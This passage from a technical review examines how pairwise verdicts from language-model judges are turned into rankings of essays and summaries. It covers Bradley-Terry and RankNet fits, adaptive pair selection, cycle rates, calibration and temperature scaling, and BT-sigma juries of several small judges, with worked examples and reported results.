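To mark essays, *LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) has a language model compare only a sample of the possible pairs, with ties allowed. RankNet turns the results into scores, which *LCES* then converts to a ranking or to marks on an existing rubric's scale.

RankNet is a neural network that learns to give the preferred item in each pair a higher score. Like Bradley-Terry, it predicts the winner from the difference between two scores, but it calculates each score from features of the text instead of fitting one separately for each text. Comparisons involving one essay can therefore affect the scores of similar essays, including those with few comparisons of their own. This should help when comparisons are scarce, although the network may also give two essays similar scores only because their features are similar.

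Shibata and Miyamura report more accurate scores, across several judge models, than earlier methods that ask a language model to mark essays directly without examples. This improvement combines the effects of comparing essays and using RankNet, so it is not evidence that RankNet beats Bradley-Terry.

### Looking one comparison ahead

In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) study how to choose which pairs human examiners compare. They sample from the full distribution over the scores instead of approximating it around its peak, and test several selection rules on simulated data.

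Their simplest rule picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, much like the probability of reordering. The others use the "knowledge gradient", which estimates the benefit of one more comparison. For each candidate pair, the program works out how the scores would change if either item won, then averages the benefit over the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The benefit can be the expected change in the ranking, the drop in uncertainty about each item's rank, or the increase in how well separated the scores are.

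The argument for looking ahead is that the most uncertain pair isn't always the most useful to compare. Two items may never have been compared, yet their results against other items may already show fairly well which is better. But the simple rule was usually the best in simulations by Jayasinghe and colleagues, which covered 5 to 25 items, 5 to 30 comparisons per item and five levels of noise, with 50 runs of each combination. It recovered the ranking best at low and moderate noise, while the rule based on separation did better at the highest level. With 10 items and 100 comparisons at that level, the separation rule put a median of 7 per cent of pairs in the wrong order, against 9 per cent for the simple rule.

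Weak judges may resemble the high-noise case, but repeating a prompt to a language model adds no new evidence, unlike showing an examiner the same pair again. With a language model, an adaptive rule therefore has to select pairs that haven't been compared yet.

### Does adaptive selection inflate reliability?

Exam researchers have a long-standing objection to adaptive selection. In a 2015 report that Jayasinghe and colleagues cite, Bramley warned that it biases the statistics and makes the results look more reliable than they are. The usual measure is scale separation reliability:

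reliability = (variance of the estimated scores − mean squared error) / variance of the estimated scores

Scores vary partly because the texts differ and partly because of error, and the formula subtracts the error. Adaptive selection can make the reliability too high because early results decide later opponents. If an average text wins its first two comparisons by luck, it is then compared with strong texts and may never meet the average ones that would expose the mistake. Errors like this spread the scores further apart, and the formula counts the extra spread as real differences between the texts. For example, if the estimated variance is 4 and the mean squared error is 1, the reliability is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. If luck raises the variance to 6 and the calculated error stays at 1, the reliability rises to 0.83, although the ranking is no better.

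One reply is a proof by Jayasinghe and colleagues that a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model converges on the true scores even when earlier results determine the next pair, provided that every pair keeps coming up. Their greedy rules can break this condition. With 15 items and 450 comparisons, the simple uncertainty rule used only 49 per cent of the possible pairs. Choosing a random pair 20 per cent of the time raised this to 72 per cent. This restored the guarantee of convergence and left the rankings about as good as before.

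That guarantee concerns the long run and assumes that each comparison is a fresh draw from the Bradley-Terry model. It gives little reassurance about a ranking built from 48 fixed answers by a language model. Jayasinghe and colleagues also propose a new reliability measure that compares the spread of the average scores with their remaining uncertainty. In their simulations, it rose as the rankings improved. But it has much the same form as the old measure, and it can still overstate reliability even as it rises. A direct test would check whether adaptive and random selection produce equally accurate rankings at the same reported reliability.

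Another reply is to check agreement directly instead of calculating it. Jayasinghe and colleagues describe a study of 26 assessments in which researchers split the judges into two groups and found that the usual reliability measure closely predicted how well the groups' rankings agreed. This supports the measure in general, but testing it under adaptive selection would also require choosing pairs separately for each group. Otherwise, both rankings could inherit the same early mistakes.

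The objection applies less to the results for language models. Fathullah and Gales measured success by correlation with human marks, which adaptive selection can't inflate by stretching the scores. Choosing pairs by the determinant avoids the problem altogether, because the verdicts don't influence the choice. The risk is greatest for an evaluator who has no human marks and stops collecting comparisons as soon as the model's own uncertainty looks low enough. A sensible precaution is to leave some randomly chosen pairs out of the fit and check how often the ranking predicts the judge's verdicts on them. This would catch a ranking distorted by early luck, but not a judge whose preferences differ from people's.

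## Contradictory and overconfident verdicts

Without human marks, an evaluator can't tell whether a judge's verdicts are right, but can still check whether they are consistent. A judge that prefers summary A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If it prefers C to A, the three verdicts form a cycle, and any ranking contradicts at least one of them.

### Counting cycles

The cycle rate is the share of groups of three texts whose verdicts form a cycle. The 16 summaries of a SummEval article make 560 groups of three, so 28 cycles would be a rate of 5 per cent. If every pair has a winner, any longer cycle also includes three texts that form a cycle of their own.

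An evaluator can count cycles from the win totals alone. In a group without a cycle, exactly one text beats both of the others. A text with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 groups, so

number of cycles = N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 − sum over texts of w(w − 1)/2

If four texts have 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, there are 4 − 2 = 2 cycles. The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced this count to measure the reliability of human judges, and *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. If the judge compared only some of the pairs, the evaluator can use the groups of three texts in which it compared all three pairs. A random 24 of the 120 pairs for a SummEval article contain only about four such groups on average, so the evaluator has to pool many articles for the estimate.

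A judge that chose winners at random would have a cycle rate of 25 per cent on average, because two of the eight possible results for the three pairs among three texts are cycles. The highest possible rate is 30 per cent for 16 texts and 40 per cent for six.

Qian and colleagues report an average cycle rate of 44 per cent for engagingness on TopicalChat, which has six replies per dialogue. With six replies, a rate that high is impossible if every pair has one winner. The likely cause is position bias. Their formula gives text i a win over text j whenever p_ij, the probability from a single presentation order, is above 0.5. If a judge favours the text shown first, i can beat j while j also beats i, and the same three texts can count as two cycles. The rate would be 200 per cent for a judge that always chose the first text and zero for one that always chose the second. This explanation is inferred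 from the formula, but if it is right, the paper's cycle rates partly measure a preference for the text shown first. Averaging the probabilities from both orders would avoid the problem.

Other published rates are mostly lower. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four fairly large judges compare the summaries that eight SummEval systems wrote for 30 articles. On coherence, the cycle rate was 0.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters), 1.4 for GPT-4o-mini, 2.2 for Qwen2.5 (72 billion) and 4.1 for Mistral Small (24 billion). Eight summaries make 56 groups of three, so a rate of 2 per cent already means about one cycle per article on average. It is therefore unsurprising that between 33 and 50 per cent of the articles had at least one cycle, though Gupta and Kumar warn that the averages hide this problem. Mistral Small's rate of 30.4 per cent on its worst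 article is more worrying, because it is higher than coin flips would be expected to produce.

On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 for Llama 4 and 15.3 for Gemini 2.5.

Some much higher figures come from different definitions. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 67.96 per cent for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of texts that belong to a contradictory group, which can be very large. Suppose a judge compares every pair of 16 summaries correctly, except that it prefers the worst to the best. The cycle rate is 2.5 per cent (14 of the 560 groups of three), but all 16 summaries belong to one contradictory group, so the *ELSPR* measure would give 100 per cent. That measure also counts a pair as tied when the verdict changes with the order in which the texts are presented, and ties can link texts into a group.

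### How much comes from near-equal texts

Even a fairly good judge will produce some cycles among texts of similar quality. Suppose each verdict depends on the true difference in quality plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Three equal texts then form a cycle 25 per cent of the time. If the texts are evenly spaced 1 unit apart, the figure falls to 4 per cent, and at 2 units apart it is below 0.1 per cent. Under this assumption, most cycles would involve texts whose exact order matters little.

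Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions with replies from many chatbots. They chose sets of three chatbots and counted how often a judge's preferences among the three replies contradicted each other. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences did so on 4.0 per cent of instructions when the chatbots differed a lot in ability and 8.5 per cent when all three were similar. Similarity in reply quality may account for more of the contradictions than these figures suggest, because a strong chatbot and a weak one can still write equally good replies to an easy instruction.

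GPT-3.5-Turbo's contradiction rate was between 20.9 and 22.9 per cent whether or not the chatbots were similar, little better than tossing a coin. Swapping the order of the replies changed at least one of its three verdicts on more than 96 per cent of instructions. Contradictions also have causes other than position bias, since GPT-4-Turbo sometimes contradicted itself even when order changed none of its verdicts. Averaging the results from both orders, instead of showing each pair in a random order, cut GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions by 17 to 44 per cent but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Asking for reasoning before the verdict reduced position bias but led to more contradictions.

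Averaging over a large set of instructions cancels out many of these contradictions. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over the whole set, they found no cycles among 20 chatbots.

Brocai and Becker give the best evidence for small judges, because they had human scores for every text and could see how far apart each pair was. This is how often four open judges gave the same verdict in both orders on the school texts, for the quarter of pairs with the closest human scores and the quarter with the most distant:

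| Judge | Closest pairs (%) | Most distant pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 3 billion | 70 | 92 |
| Ministral 3, 14 billion | 73 | 97 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 9 | 46 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 57 | 96 |

They counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed with the order of the texts. Under this rule, the rate of full cycles was 0.0 per cent for all six of their judges on both datasets. The rule explains part of this result, since it removes the close calls most likely to form cycles. The remaining contradictions were mostly milder ones, in which the judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. These affected 3.6 to 29.3 per cent of groups. They needn't be mistakes, because two differences too small for the judge to detect can add up to one that it can.

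Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) also found in *TrustJudge* that ties cause most contradictions. They counted every set of four or five replies that contained a contradiction, including the milder sort. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as judge, 15.2 per cent of sets had one. This fell to 4.4 per cent when they used the model's probabilities to break ties, instead of declaring a tie whenever the two orders disagreed.

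The evidence suggests that judges capable of the task are inconsistent mainly when the two texts are nearly equal in quality. Weak judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo are inconsistent across a wider range of pairs, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma changed its verdict on more than half of even the pairs furthest apart in quality.

Errors on distant pairs also do more damage to the ranking. In the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by the difference between the two texts' scores, so a reversal between near-equal texts barely changes it. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that each agreed with a simulated human on exactly 60 per cent of pairs but made their errors in different places. The ranking got worse as more of the errors fell on distant pairs.

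This may be why repairing cycles doesn't seem to help much. Gupta and Kumar tried a method that finds the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts. It agreed with human rankings better than counting wins did for one judge, worse for another and equally well for the other two. The published figures look like correlations for a single ranking of the eight systems. If so, each difference comes from just one pair of systems changing places.

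A low cycle rate doesn't guarantee a good or even a stable ranking. Pokharel and colleagues describe a method that shuffles the candidates and then answers every comparison according to that random order. It never produces a cycle, but its ranking is different each time. When they had language models prioritise people for housing support and emergency care, a Llama model had the fewest cycles, while a Qwen model's rankings changed least between runs. Even a judge that does well on both measures may rank badly, since one that always preferred the longer text would score perfectly on both.

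### A clean order that no scores fit

Verdicts can be free of cycles and still be inconsistent in size. Suppose a judge compares three texts and gives these two-order averages. The last column shows the probabilities from the best-fitting soft Bradley-Terry scores:

| Pair | Judge's probability for the first-named text | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 1 against 3 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
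| 2 against 3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Text 1 beats both of the others in direct comparisons, and text 2 beats text 3, so counting wins gives the order 1, 2, 3. But averaging the win probabilities puts text 2 first, with 0.70 against 0.55 for text 1 and 0.25 for text 3. Soft Bradley-Terry also puts text 2 first, with scores of 0.15, 0.59 and −0.74 for texts 1, 2 and 3.

The sizes of these preferences are inconsistent because odds should multiply. The odds that text 1 beats text 2 are 1.22 to 1, and the odds that text 2 beats text 3 are 19 to 1. The odds that text 1 beats text 3 should therefore be about 23 to 1, a probability of 0.96, but the judge gave 0.55.

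The probabilities alone don't show which ranking is right. If text 3 is far worse than text 2, the 0.95 is useful evidence that text 2 is good. If the judge's probabilities are too extreme, counting wins is safer.

Xu and colleagues measure this misfit by predicting each of the three probabilities from the other two, as above, and calculating how far the predictions are from the judge's actual probabilities. Their measure, which is zero for a perfect fit, ranged from 0.112 to 0.143 for GPT-4-Turbo and from 0.259 to 0.265 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. It can detect differences that a count of contradictions misses. GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself at the same rate on two sets of chatbots, but the sizes of its preferences were less consistent with each other on one of them.

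### When hard fits beat soft ones

If a judge's probabilities fitted the Bradley-Terry model exactly, hard and soft fits would rank the texts in the same order. The results from Qian and colleagues show that for some small judges they don't. These are the Spearman correlations on SummEval, with every comparison and with both fits based on two-order averages:

| Judge | Coherence, hard | Coherence, soft | All four qualities, hard | All four qualities, soft |
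|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 51.4 | 44.8 | 44.6 | 42.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 47.0 | 42.0 | 45.5 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 32.9 | 30.7 | 36.1 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 46.9 | 46.5 | 45.2 | 44.4 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 61.6 | 61.2 | 50.0 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 13.3 | 13.4 | 16.0 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 48.4 | 45.0 | 45.3 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 32.5 | 34.4 | 34.2 | 34.1 |

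Using only which text Qwen2.5-7B preferred, and ignoring how strongly, improved the coherence ranking by 6.6 points. Doing the same for Gemma, the most accurate of these judges, made little difference.

Qian and colleagues found that, on coherence, judges with higher cycle rates generally gained more from a hard fit. Mistral had a high cycle rate but did better with the soft fit, an exception they leave to future work.

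Cycles seem unlikely to be a direct cause. The two fits disagree in the three-text example even though it has no cycle. When close calls do form a cycle, a hard fit counts each as a full win, while a soft fit treats them as near-draws, so cycles should harm hard fits more. More plausibly, some judges give unreliable probabilities, which produce both cycles and preferences of the wrong strength. Mistral would then be a judge whose verdicts are inconsistent but whose confidence is still somewhat informative. First-place bias may also distort the cycle rates, which makes the link harder to interpret.

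The advantage also varies with the task. On TopicalChat, averaged over the four qualities, Mistral scored 48.4 with the hard fit and 40.4 with the soft one, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.7 with the hard fit and 53.3 with the soft one. Knowing which model is the judge is therefore not enough to choose a fit. But in the 2024 experiments by Liusie and colleagues, the two fits differed very little on complete sets.

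### Calibration and temperature scaling

Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The confidence in a comparison is the larger of p and 1 − p. If a judge is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the verdicts it gives with a confidence of 0.8 agree with the human marks.

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts the comparisons into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of comparisons in its bin. Suppose one bin holds 60 comparisons with an average confidence of 90 per cent and an accuracy of 75 per cent, and another holds 40 with an average confidence of 60 per cent and an accuracy of 55 per cent. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points.

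A judge can be well calibrated without being accurate. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a classifier can be perfectly calibrated by always predicting the outcome's overall frequency. A judge that gave every pair a probability of 0.5 would be calibrated in this sense but useless for ranking.

Temperature scaling corrects confidence that is too high or too low overall. Like the temperature used in sampling, it divides the log odds by a constant T:

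new p = logistic(ln(p/(1 − p))/T)

A temperature above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. With T = 2, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81. The preferred text never changes, because each probability stays on the same side of 0.5.

Fathullah and Gales report these calibration errors for the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 on SummEval, in per cent:

| Probabilities | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
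|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 9.8 | 3.8 | 9.9 | 11.9 |
| Two-order average | 2.8 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| One order, temperature scaled | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Two-order average, temperature scaled | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Averaging the two orders removes much of the error without any human marks. When the judge's answers conflict, the average moves towards 0.5, which lowers confidence where the judge is least consistent. Temperature scaling of one-order probabilities reduces the error even further, but it needs human marks to choose T. Fathullah and Gales chose a separate temperature for each quality on the same data they used to measure the error, so the error they report after scaling is probably a little too low.

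The Qwen2.5 judges ranked texts by coherence better than Flan-T5 did overall, but they were more overconfident. Overconfidence is also common outside text comparison. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models as content moderators, found that the best temperatures for general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0.

### Whether temperature can change a ranking

Fathullah and Gales conclude that temperature scaling "has no impact at all on the predicted rankings". Their proof starts from the condition for the best soft Bradley-Terry scores, which they write as

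sum over comparisons of (p_ij − logistic(s_i − s_j)) = 0

Setting a single term of the sum to zero gives p_ij = logistic(s_i − s_j), so the log odds, ln(p_ij/(1 − p_ij)), equal s_i − s_j. Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a positive number T. This divides every score difference by T, which doesn't change the order of the scores.

The step from the sum to a single term is valid only if every term is zero, meaning the probabilities fit the model exactly. In general, positive and negative terms cancel. Qian and colleagues give the same derivation but say it holds only in this ideal case.

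The three-text example shows what can happen otherwise. Its average probabilities, which give the same order as soft Bradley-Terry on a complete set, change with temperature:

| Temperature | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Top text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.644 | 0.331 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.700 | 0.250 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.599 | 0.699 | 0.202 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.691 | 0.655 | 0.155 | 1 |

Text 1 takes the lead when the temperature falls below about 0.29. At that point the probability of 0.95 has risen almost to 1 and can hardly go higher, while the two probabilities of 0.55 have reached two thirds and are still rising. At temperatures close to zero, every probability is almost 0 or 1, and the method becomes the same as counting wins.

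That example requires sharpening the probabilities, but calibrating an overconfident judge flattens them, which can also change the winner. Suppose text 1 beats texts 2 and 3 with probability 0.70 each, and text 2 beats text 3 with probability 0.999. Text 1 then leads text 2 by an average probability of 0.70 to 0.65, but at a temperature of 2, text 2 leads by 0.68 to 0.60. As the temperature rises, the ranking approaches the order of the average log odds, in which a few extreme probabilities can outweigh many moderate ones.

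Temperature scaling preserves the ranking under a weaker condition than an exact fit. The condition is that whenever the judge prefers text i to text j, it also gives i at least as high a probability as j against every other text. Scaling preserves these inequalities, so i's total stays ahead of j's. The example breaks this condition because text 1 beats text 2 but does much worse than text 2 against text 3.

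Temperature scaling keeps single items in the same order of confidence, as *Safety-Flag* says, but it can change a ranking of texts. The ranking depends on sums of probabilities, and the order of the sums can change even when the order of the individual probabilities does not.

The size of this effect in practice is less clear. A hard fit is the limit as the temperature approaches zero, so the 6.6-point gap for Qwen2.5-7B on coherence is evidence that the effect can be large. Fathullah and Gales don't report rankings made from calibrated probabilities. For a judge like Qwen2.5-7B, the temperature that gives the best calibration may even worsen the ranking, since calibration would move the probabilities away from the hard verdicts that worked better.

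### Spotting a bad ranking

To identify unreliable rankings, Fathullah and Gales calculate the entropy of the Gaussian approximation to the scores, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. They treat low entropy as a sign of a reliable ranking.

A test on SummEval checked whether entropy can identify bad rankings. It split the 100 articles at the median by how well their rankings agreed with human marks. The detection score (the area under the ROC curve) is the percentage chance that entropy correctly separates a randomly chosen good ranking from a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing would score 50. Averaged over the four qualities, the linear Gaussian model scored 54.6 with Flan-T5, while the four models with an S-shaped function scored between 64.1 and 64.9. Adding absolute marks raised the score to 65.9. Among the Qwen2.5 judges, better rankings did not reliably bring higher detection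 scores, which were 60.8 at 3 billion parameters, 65.7 at 7 billion and 61.7 at 14 billion.

The linear model did poorly because its uncertainty depends only on which pairs the judge compared, so it is the same for every article when the set of comparisons is complete. The entropy should therefore contain no information. With 50 articles in each group, chance alone moves the score for one quality by about 6 points, so 54.6 is consistent with an uninformative entropy.

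A score of 65 is better than chance but too low to rely on for a single article. Soft Bradley-Terry's entropy also doesn't measure how well the fitted scores match the judge's probabilities, because on a complete set it depends only on the gaps between the scores. The earlier three summaries, with two-order averages of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.60, have gaps of 0.44, 0.89 and 1.33. The three texts with averages of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.95 have the same gaps and therefore the same entropy, although the model's error on each probability is about 0.01 for the summaries and 0.16 for the texts. The average size of these errors would be an obvious warning sign to test.

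Entropy also rises as the fitted scores move apart, because the logistic curve is flatter at large score differences. One might expect it to fall, since a judge that separates the texts clearly should be easier to trust. Fathullah and Gales say more work is needed to understand which models give good uncertainty estimates.

To check whether overconfidence could explain the late drop in correlation in their selection experiments, they removed the least confident comparisons step by step and measured the accuracy of the rest. Accuracy rose at first, as expected, but fell when only the most confident comparisons were left. Temperature scaling can't correct this because it doesn't change the order of the comparisons by confidence. They suggest averaging over several prompts or several judges, but didn't test either.

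The order of selection may also contribute. The rule based on the probability of reordering favours close pairs, so the most lopsided comparisons tend to come last. In the three-text example, the two comparisons at 0.55 put text 1 first, and adding the comparison at 0.95 moves text 2 ahead of it. If the human raters preferred text 1, the extra comparison makes the ranking worse.

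## Combining several small judges

Different judges make partly different mistakes, so combining them should cancel some of the errors. Qian and colleagues tested this with a "jury" of the eight small open models they also ran as single judges. The hard part is deciding how much each judge should count without human marks to check it against.

### Why a joint fit treats every judge alike

The obvious method is to fit one soft Bradley-Terry model to the probabilities of all K judges. For texts i and j, the judges together contribute this to the log-likelihood:

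sum over k of [p_ij^(k) × ln(logistic(s_i − s_j)) + (1 − p_ij^(k)) × ln(1 − logistic(s_i − s_j))]

There is only one set of scores, so the two logarithms are the same for every judge. If q_ij is the average of the judges' probabilities, the sum is

K × [q_ij × ln(logistic(s_i − s_j)) + (1 − q_ij) × ln(1 − logistic(s_i − s_j))]

For each pair, the K judges together contribute K times as much to the log-likelihood as a single judge with their average probability, q_ij. Multiplying the log-likelihood by K doesn't change which scores maximize it, so fitting all the judges at once gives the same scores as averaging their probabilities first.

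Averaging the probabilities from eight judges gives a nearly random judge the same weight as the best one. On SummEval, Llama-3.2-3B scores 15.7 by itself and Gemma-2-9B scores 50.4, yet each supplies one eighth of the average. A judge whose probabilities are close to 0.5 does less damage than its equal weight suggests, because those probabilities barely move the average.

### A parameter for each judge

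BT-sigma, the model that Qian and colleagues propose, gives each judge k a parameter sigma_k that divides the score differences:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = logistic((s_i − s_j)/sigma_k)

A judge with a small sigma_k responds sharply to differences in quality. If two texts are 1 unit apart, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the better one is 0.88 when sigma_k is 0.5 and 0.62 when sigma_k is 2. The program fits the scores and every sigma_k together by maximising the likelihood, without human marks. Doubling every score and every sigma_k leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the ratios between the judges' sigma_k values matter. Reversing the sign of every score and every sigma_k also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so sigma_k has to stay positive.

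At the best fit, each judge satisfies

sum over pairs of (s_i − s_j) × (p_ij^(k) − logistic((s_i − s_j)/sigma_k)) = 0

If a judge favors the higher-scoring text more strongly than the model predicts, this sum is positive and the program lowers sigma_k. If the judge favors that text only weakly, or often favors the lower-scoring one, the program raises sigma_k.

On a complete set of comparisons, the resulting ranking is that of a weighted average. Differentiating the log-likelihood with respect to s_i puts a factor of 1/sigma_k in front of each of judge k's comparisons. Let a_i^(k) be judge k's average probability for text i, after averaging the two orders. Then at the best scores

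sum over k of (N − 1) × a_i^(k)/sigma_k = sum over k and every other text j of (1/sigma_k) × logistic((s_i − s_j)/sigma_k)

The rest follows the proof for a single judge. Adding 0.5/sigma_k for each judge to both sides supplies the missing term for the text's comparison with itself, and the right side becomes the same increasing function of s_i for every text. So the texts rank by the sum of a_i^(k)/sigma_k over the judges, or equivalently by an average that weights each judge in proportion to 1/sigma_k. Once the weights are known, the evaluator could get the same ranking without computing Bradley-Terry scores.

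### Two judges who disagree

Suppose two judges compare three summaries and give these two-order averages:

| Comparison | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| A over C | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| B over C | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Both judges put C last, but judge 1 prefers A to B and judge 2 prefers B to A. With the product of the two sigma_k values set to 1, the best fit is 0.47 for judge 1 and 2.12 for judge 2. Judge 1 therefore gets about 4.5 times the weight of judge 2, or 82 per cent of the total.

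| Summary | Judge 1's average | Judge 2's average | Equal weights | BT-sigma weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.775 | 0.475 | 0.625 | 0.720 |
| B | 0.650 | 0.675 | 0.663 | 0.655 |
| C | 0.075 | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.125 |

B ranks first with equal weights, but BT-sigma ranks A first. The fitted scores are 0.47, 0.34 and −0.80, in the same order as the weighted averages.

### Crowd-BT and other older models

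The problem of unequal judges is older than language models. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT for paid online workers, some of whom click at random. Each worker k has a probability eta_k of agreeing with the true preference, so

P(worker k prefers i to j) = eta_k × logistic(s_i − s_j) + (1 − eta_k) × logistic(s_j − s_i)

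An eta_k of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At 0.5, either answer has probability 0.5 regardless of the scores, so the worker's answers have no effect on them. Near 0, the model treats the worker as almost always wrong and reverses the answers.

Crowd-BT and BT-sigma make different assumptions about easy pairs. In Crowd-BT, a judge with an eta_k of 0.8 errs about 20 per cent of the time however far apart two texts are in quality, while in BT-sigma any judge's error rate falls towards zero as the gap grows. BT-sigma's assumption suits a judge that errs only on close pairs. Crowd-BT's may better suit some very weak judges, such as the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which was unreliable even on distant pairs.

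Chen and colleagues also mention an earlier model by Volkovs and Zemel that treats a worker's quality as a variance inside a logistic formula, which is close to what sigma_k does. They rejected it because it doesn't distinguish random workers from malicious ones. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes another related approach, which adds a noise parameter for each annotator to both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models. BT-sigma's main addition is the use of probabilities instead of verdicts.

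### What eight judges achieve

These are the Spearman correlations with human scores, averaged over the four qualities in each dataset. The last two rows are for the best single judge.

| Method | SummEval | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 45.2 | 54.6 |
| Hard Bradley-Terry | 47.3 | 57.3 |
| Crowd-BT | 48.4 | not tested |
| Hard BT-sigma | 48.3 | 60.2 |
| Soft Bradley-Terry | 49.4 | 58.5 |
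| Soft Bradley-Terry, temperature scaled | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| BT-sigma | 50.5 | 59.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B alone, soft Bradley-Terry | 50.4 | 59.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B alone, hard Bradley-Terry | 50.0 | 63.7 |

Qian and colleagues stress the improvement over average probability, which is more than 5 points on both datasets. But much of that improvement is the gap between averaging and soft Bradley-Terry, which shouldn't exist on complete data and probably comes from averaging only one order. Soft Bradley-Terry is the fairer baseline, and BT-sigma beats it by 1.1 points on SummEval and 1.4 on TopicalChat. The paper's significance tests compare the new methods only with average probability, so it is unclear whether these smaller gains would hold on other data.

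On SummEval, most of the gain comes from coherence, which rises from 53.9 to 57.4. Relevance gains 1.0 and fluency 0.3, while consistency falls by 0.4. A separate sigma_k for each quality adds only about 0.1, so one parameter per judge seems to be enough.

BT-sigma also did slightly better than temperature scaling, even though Qian and colleagues chose each judge's temperature using human marks on the test data. However, they chose the temperatures for the best calibration, not the best ranking.

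BT-sigma's lead over Crowd-BT seems to come from its use of probabilities, not from a better description of unreliable judges. Crowd-BT uses only verdicts, and the version of BT-sigma that also uses only verdicts scores almost the same on SummEval (48.3 against 48.4).

### Whether a jury is worth eight times the calls

Gemma-2-9B alone nearly matches the jury on SummEval and beats it by 3.8 points on TopicalChat with a hard fit. The jury needs 192,000 calls for each SummEval quality, compared with 24,000 for Gemma. The jury ranks summaries better than Gemma on consistency (47.5 against 44.9) and fluency (43.0 against 40.2), but worse on relevance and much worse on coherence, where Gemma scores 61.2.

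An evaluator without human marks wouldn't know that Gemma was the best judge, or that a hard fit suited it on dialogue. With soft Bradley-Terry, the eight judges individually average 38.6 on SummEval and 40.5 on TopicalChat. The jury is therefore far better than a judge picked at random, and it mainly protects against picking a bad one. An evaluator with enough human marks to identify the best judge needs the jury much less.

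More judges didn't reliably help. Qian and colleagues tried smaller juries on TopicalChat, choosing one subset of the judges for each size:

| Judges | Soft Bradley-Terry | BT-sigma | Hard BT-sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 60.2 |
| 7 | 54.0 | 55.1 | 52.8 |
| 6 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 56.8 |
| 5 | 56.7 | 59.5 | 55.8 |
| 4 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 63.3 |
| 3 | 59.0 | 58.9 | 63.5 |
| 2 | 50.9 | 53.0 | 50.5 |

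Three judges did about as well as eight with BT-sigma, and better than eight with its hard version. Seven did worse than six, so which judges are used matters more than how many.

In a third test, on NovelEval, judges ranked passages by how relevant they were to a question. BT-sigma scored 46.9, while soft Bradley-Terry and Gemma alone both scored 45.3. This is the jury's clearest win over its best member, but the test used only seven questions. Qian and colleagues dropped the other 14 because average probability on those questions had almost no correlation with the human ranking. An evaluator without human marks couldn't make that selection.

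### What sigma_k measures

Qian and colleagues interpret 1/sigma_k as a judge's reliability. On SummEval, it has a Pearson correlation of 0.90 with how free the judge's comparisons are of cycles and 0.72 with the accuracy of the judge's own rankings. On TopicalChat, the figures are 0.93 and 0.67. The 0.72 is very uncertain because there are only eight judges, and a rough 95 per cent interval runs from 0.03 to 0.95. The cycle rates may also partly reflect a preference for the text shown first.

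Confidence also affects sigma_k. In the example, multiplying judge 2's log odds by 4 changes its probabilities from 0.35, 0.60 and 0.70 to 0.08, 0.84 and 0.97. Its verdicts and the number of cycles stay the same, but its weight rises from less than a quarter of judge 1's to about 1.5 times judge 1's, and B moves into first place.

A judge's extra confidence counts twice in the weighted average, because more extreme probabilities shift any average more and the judge also gets a larger weight. This is reasonable if confident judges are usually right, but risky with small judges, which can be overconfident. Calibrating each judge first would help, but that requires the human marks that BT-sigma is meant to avoid.

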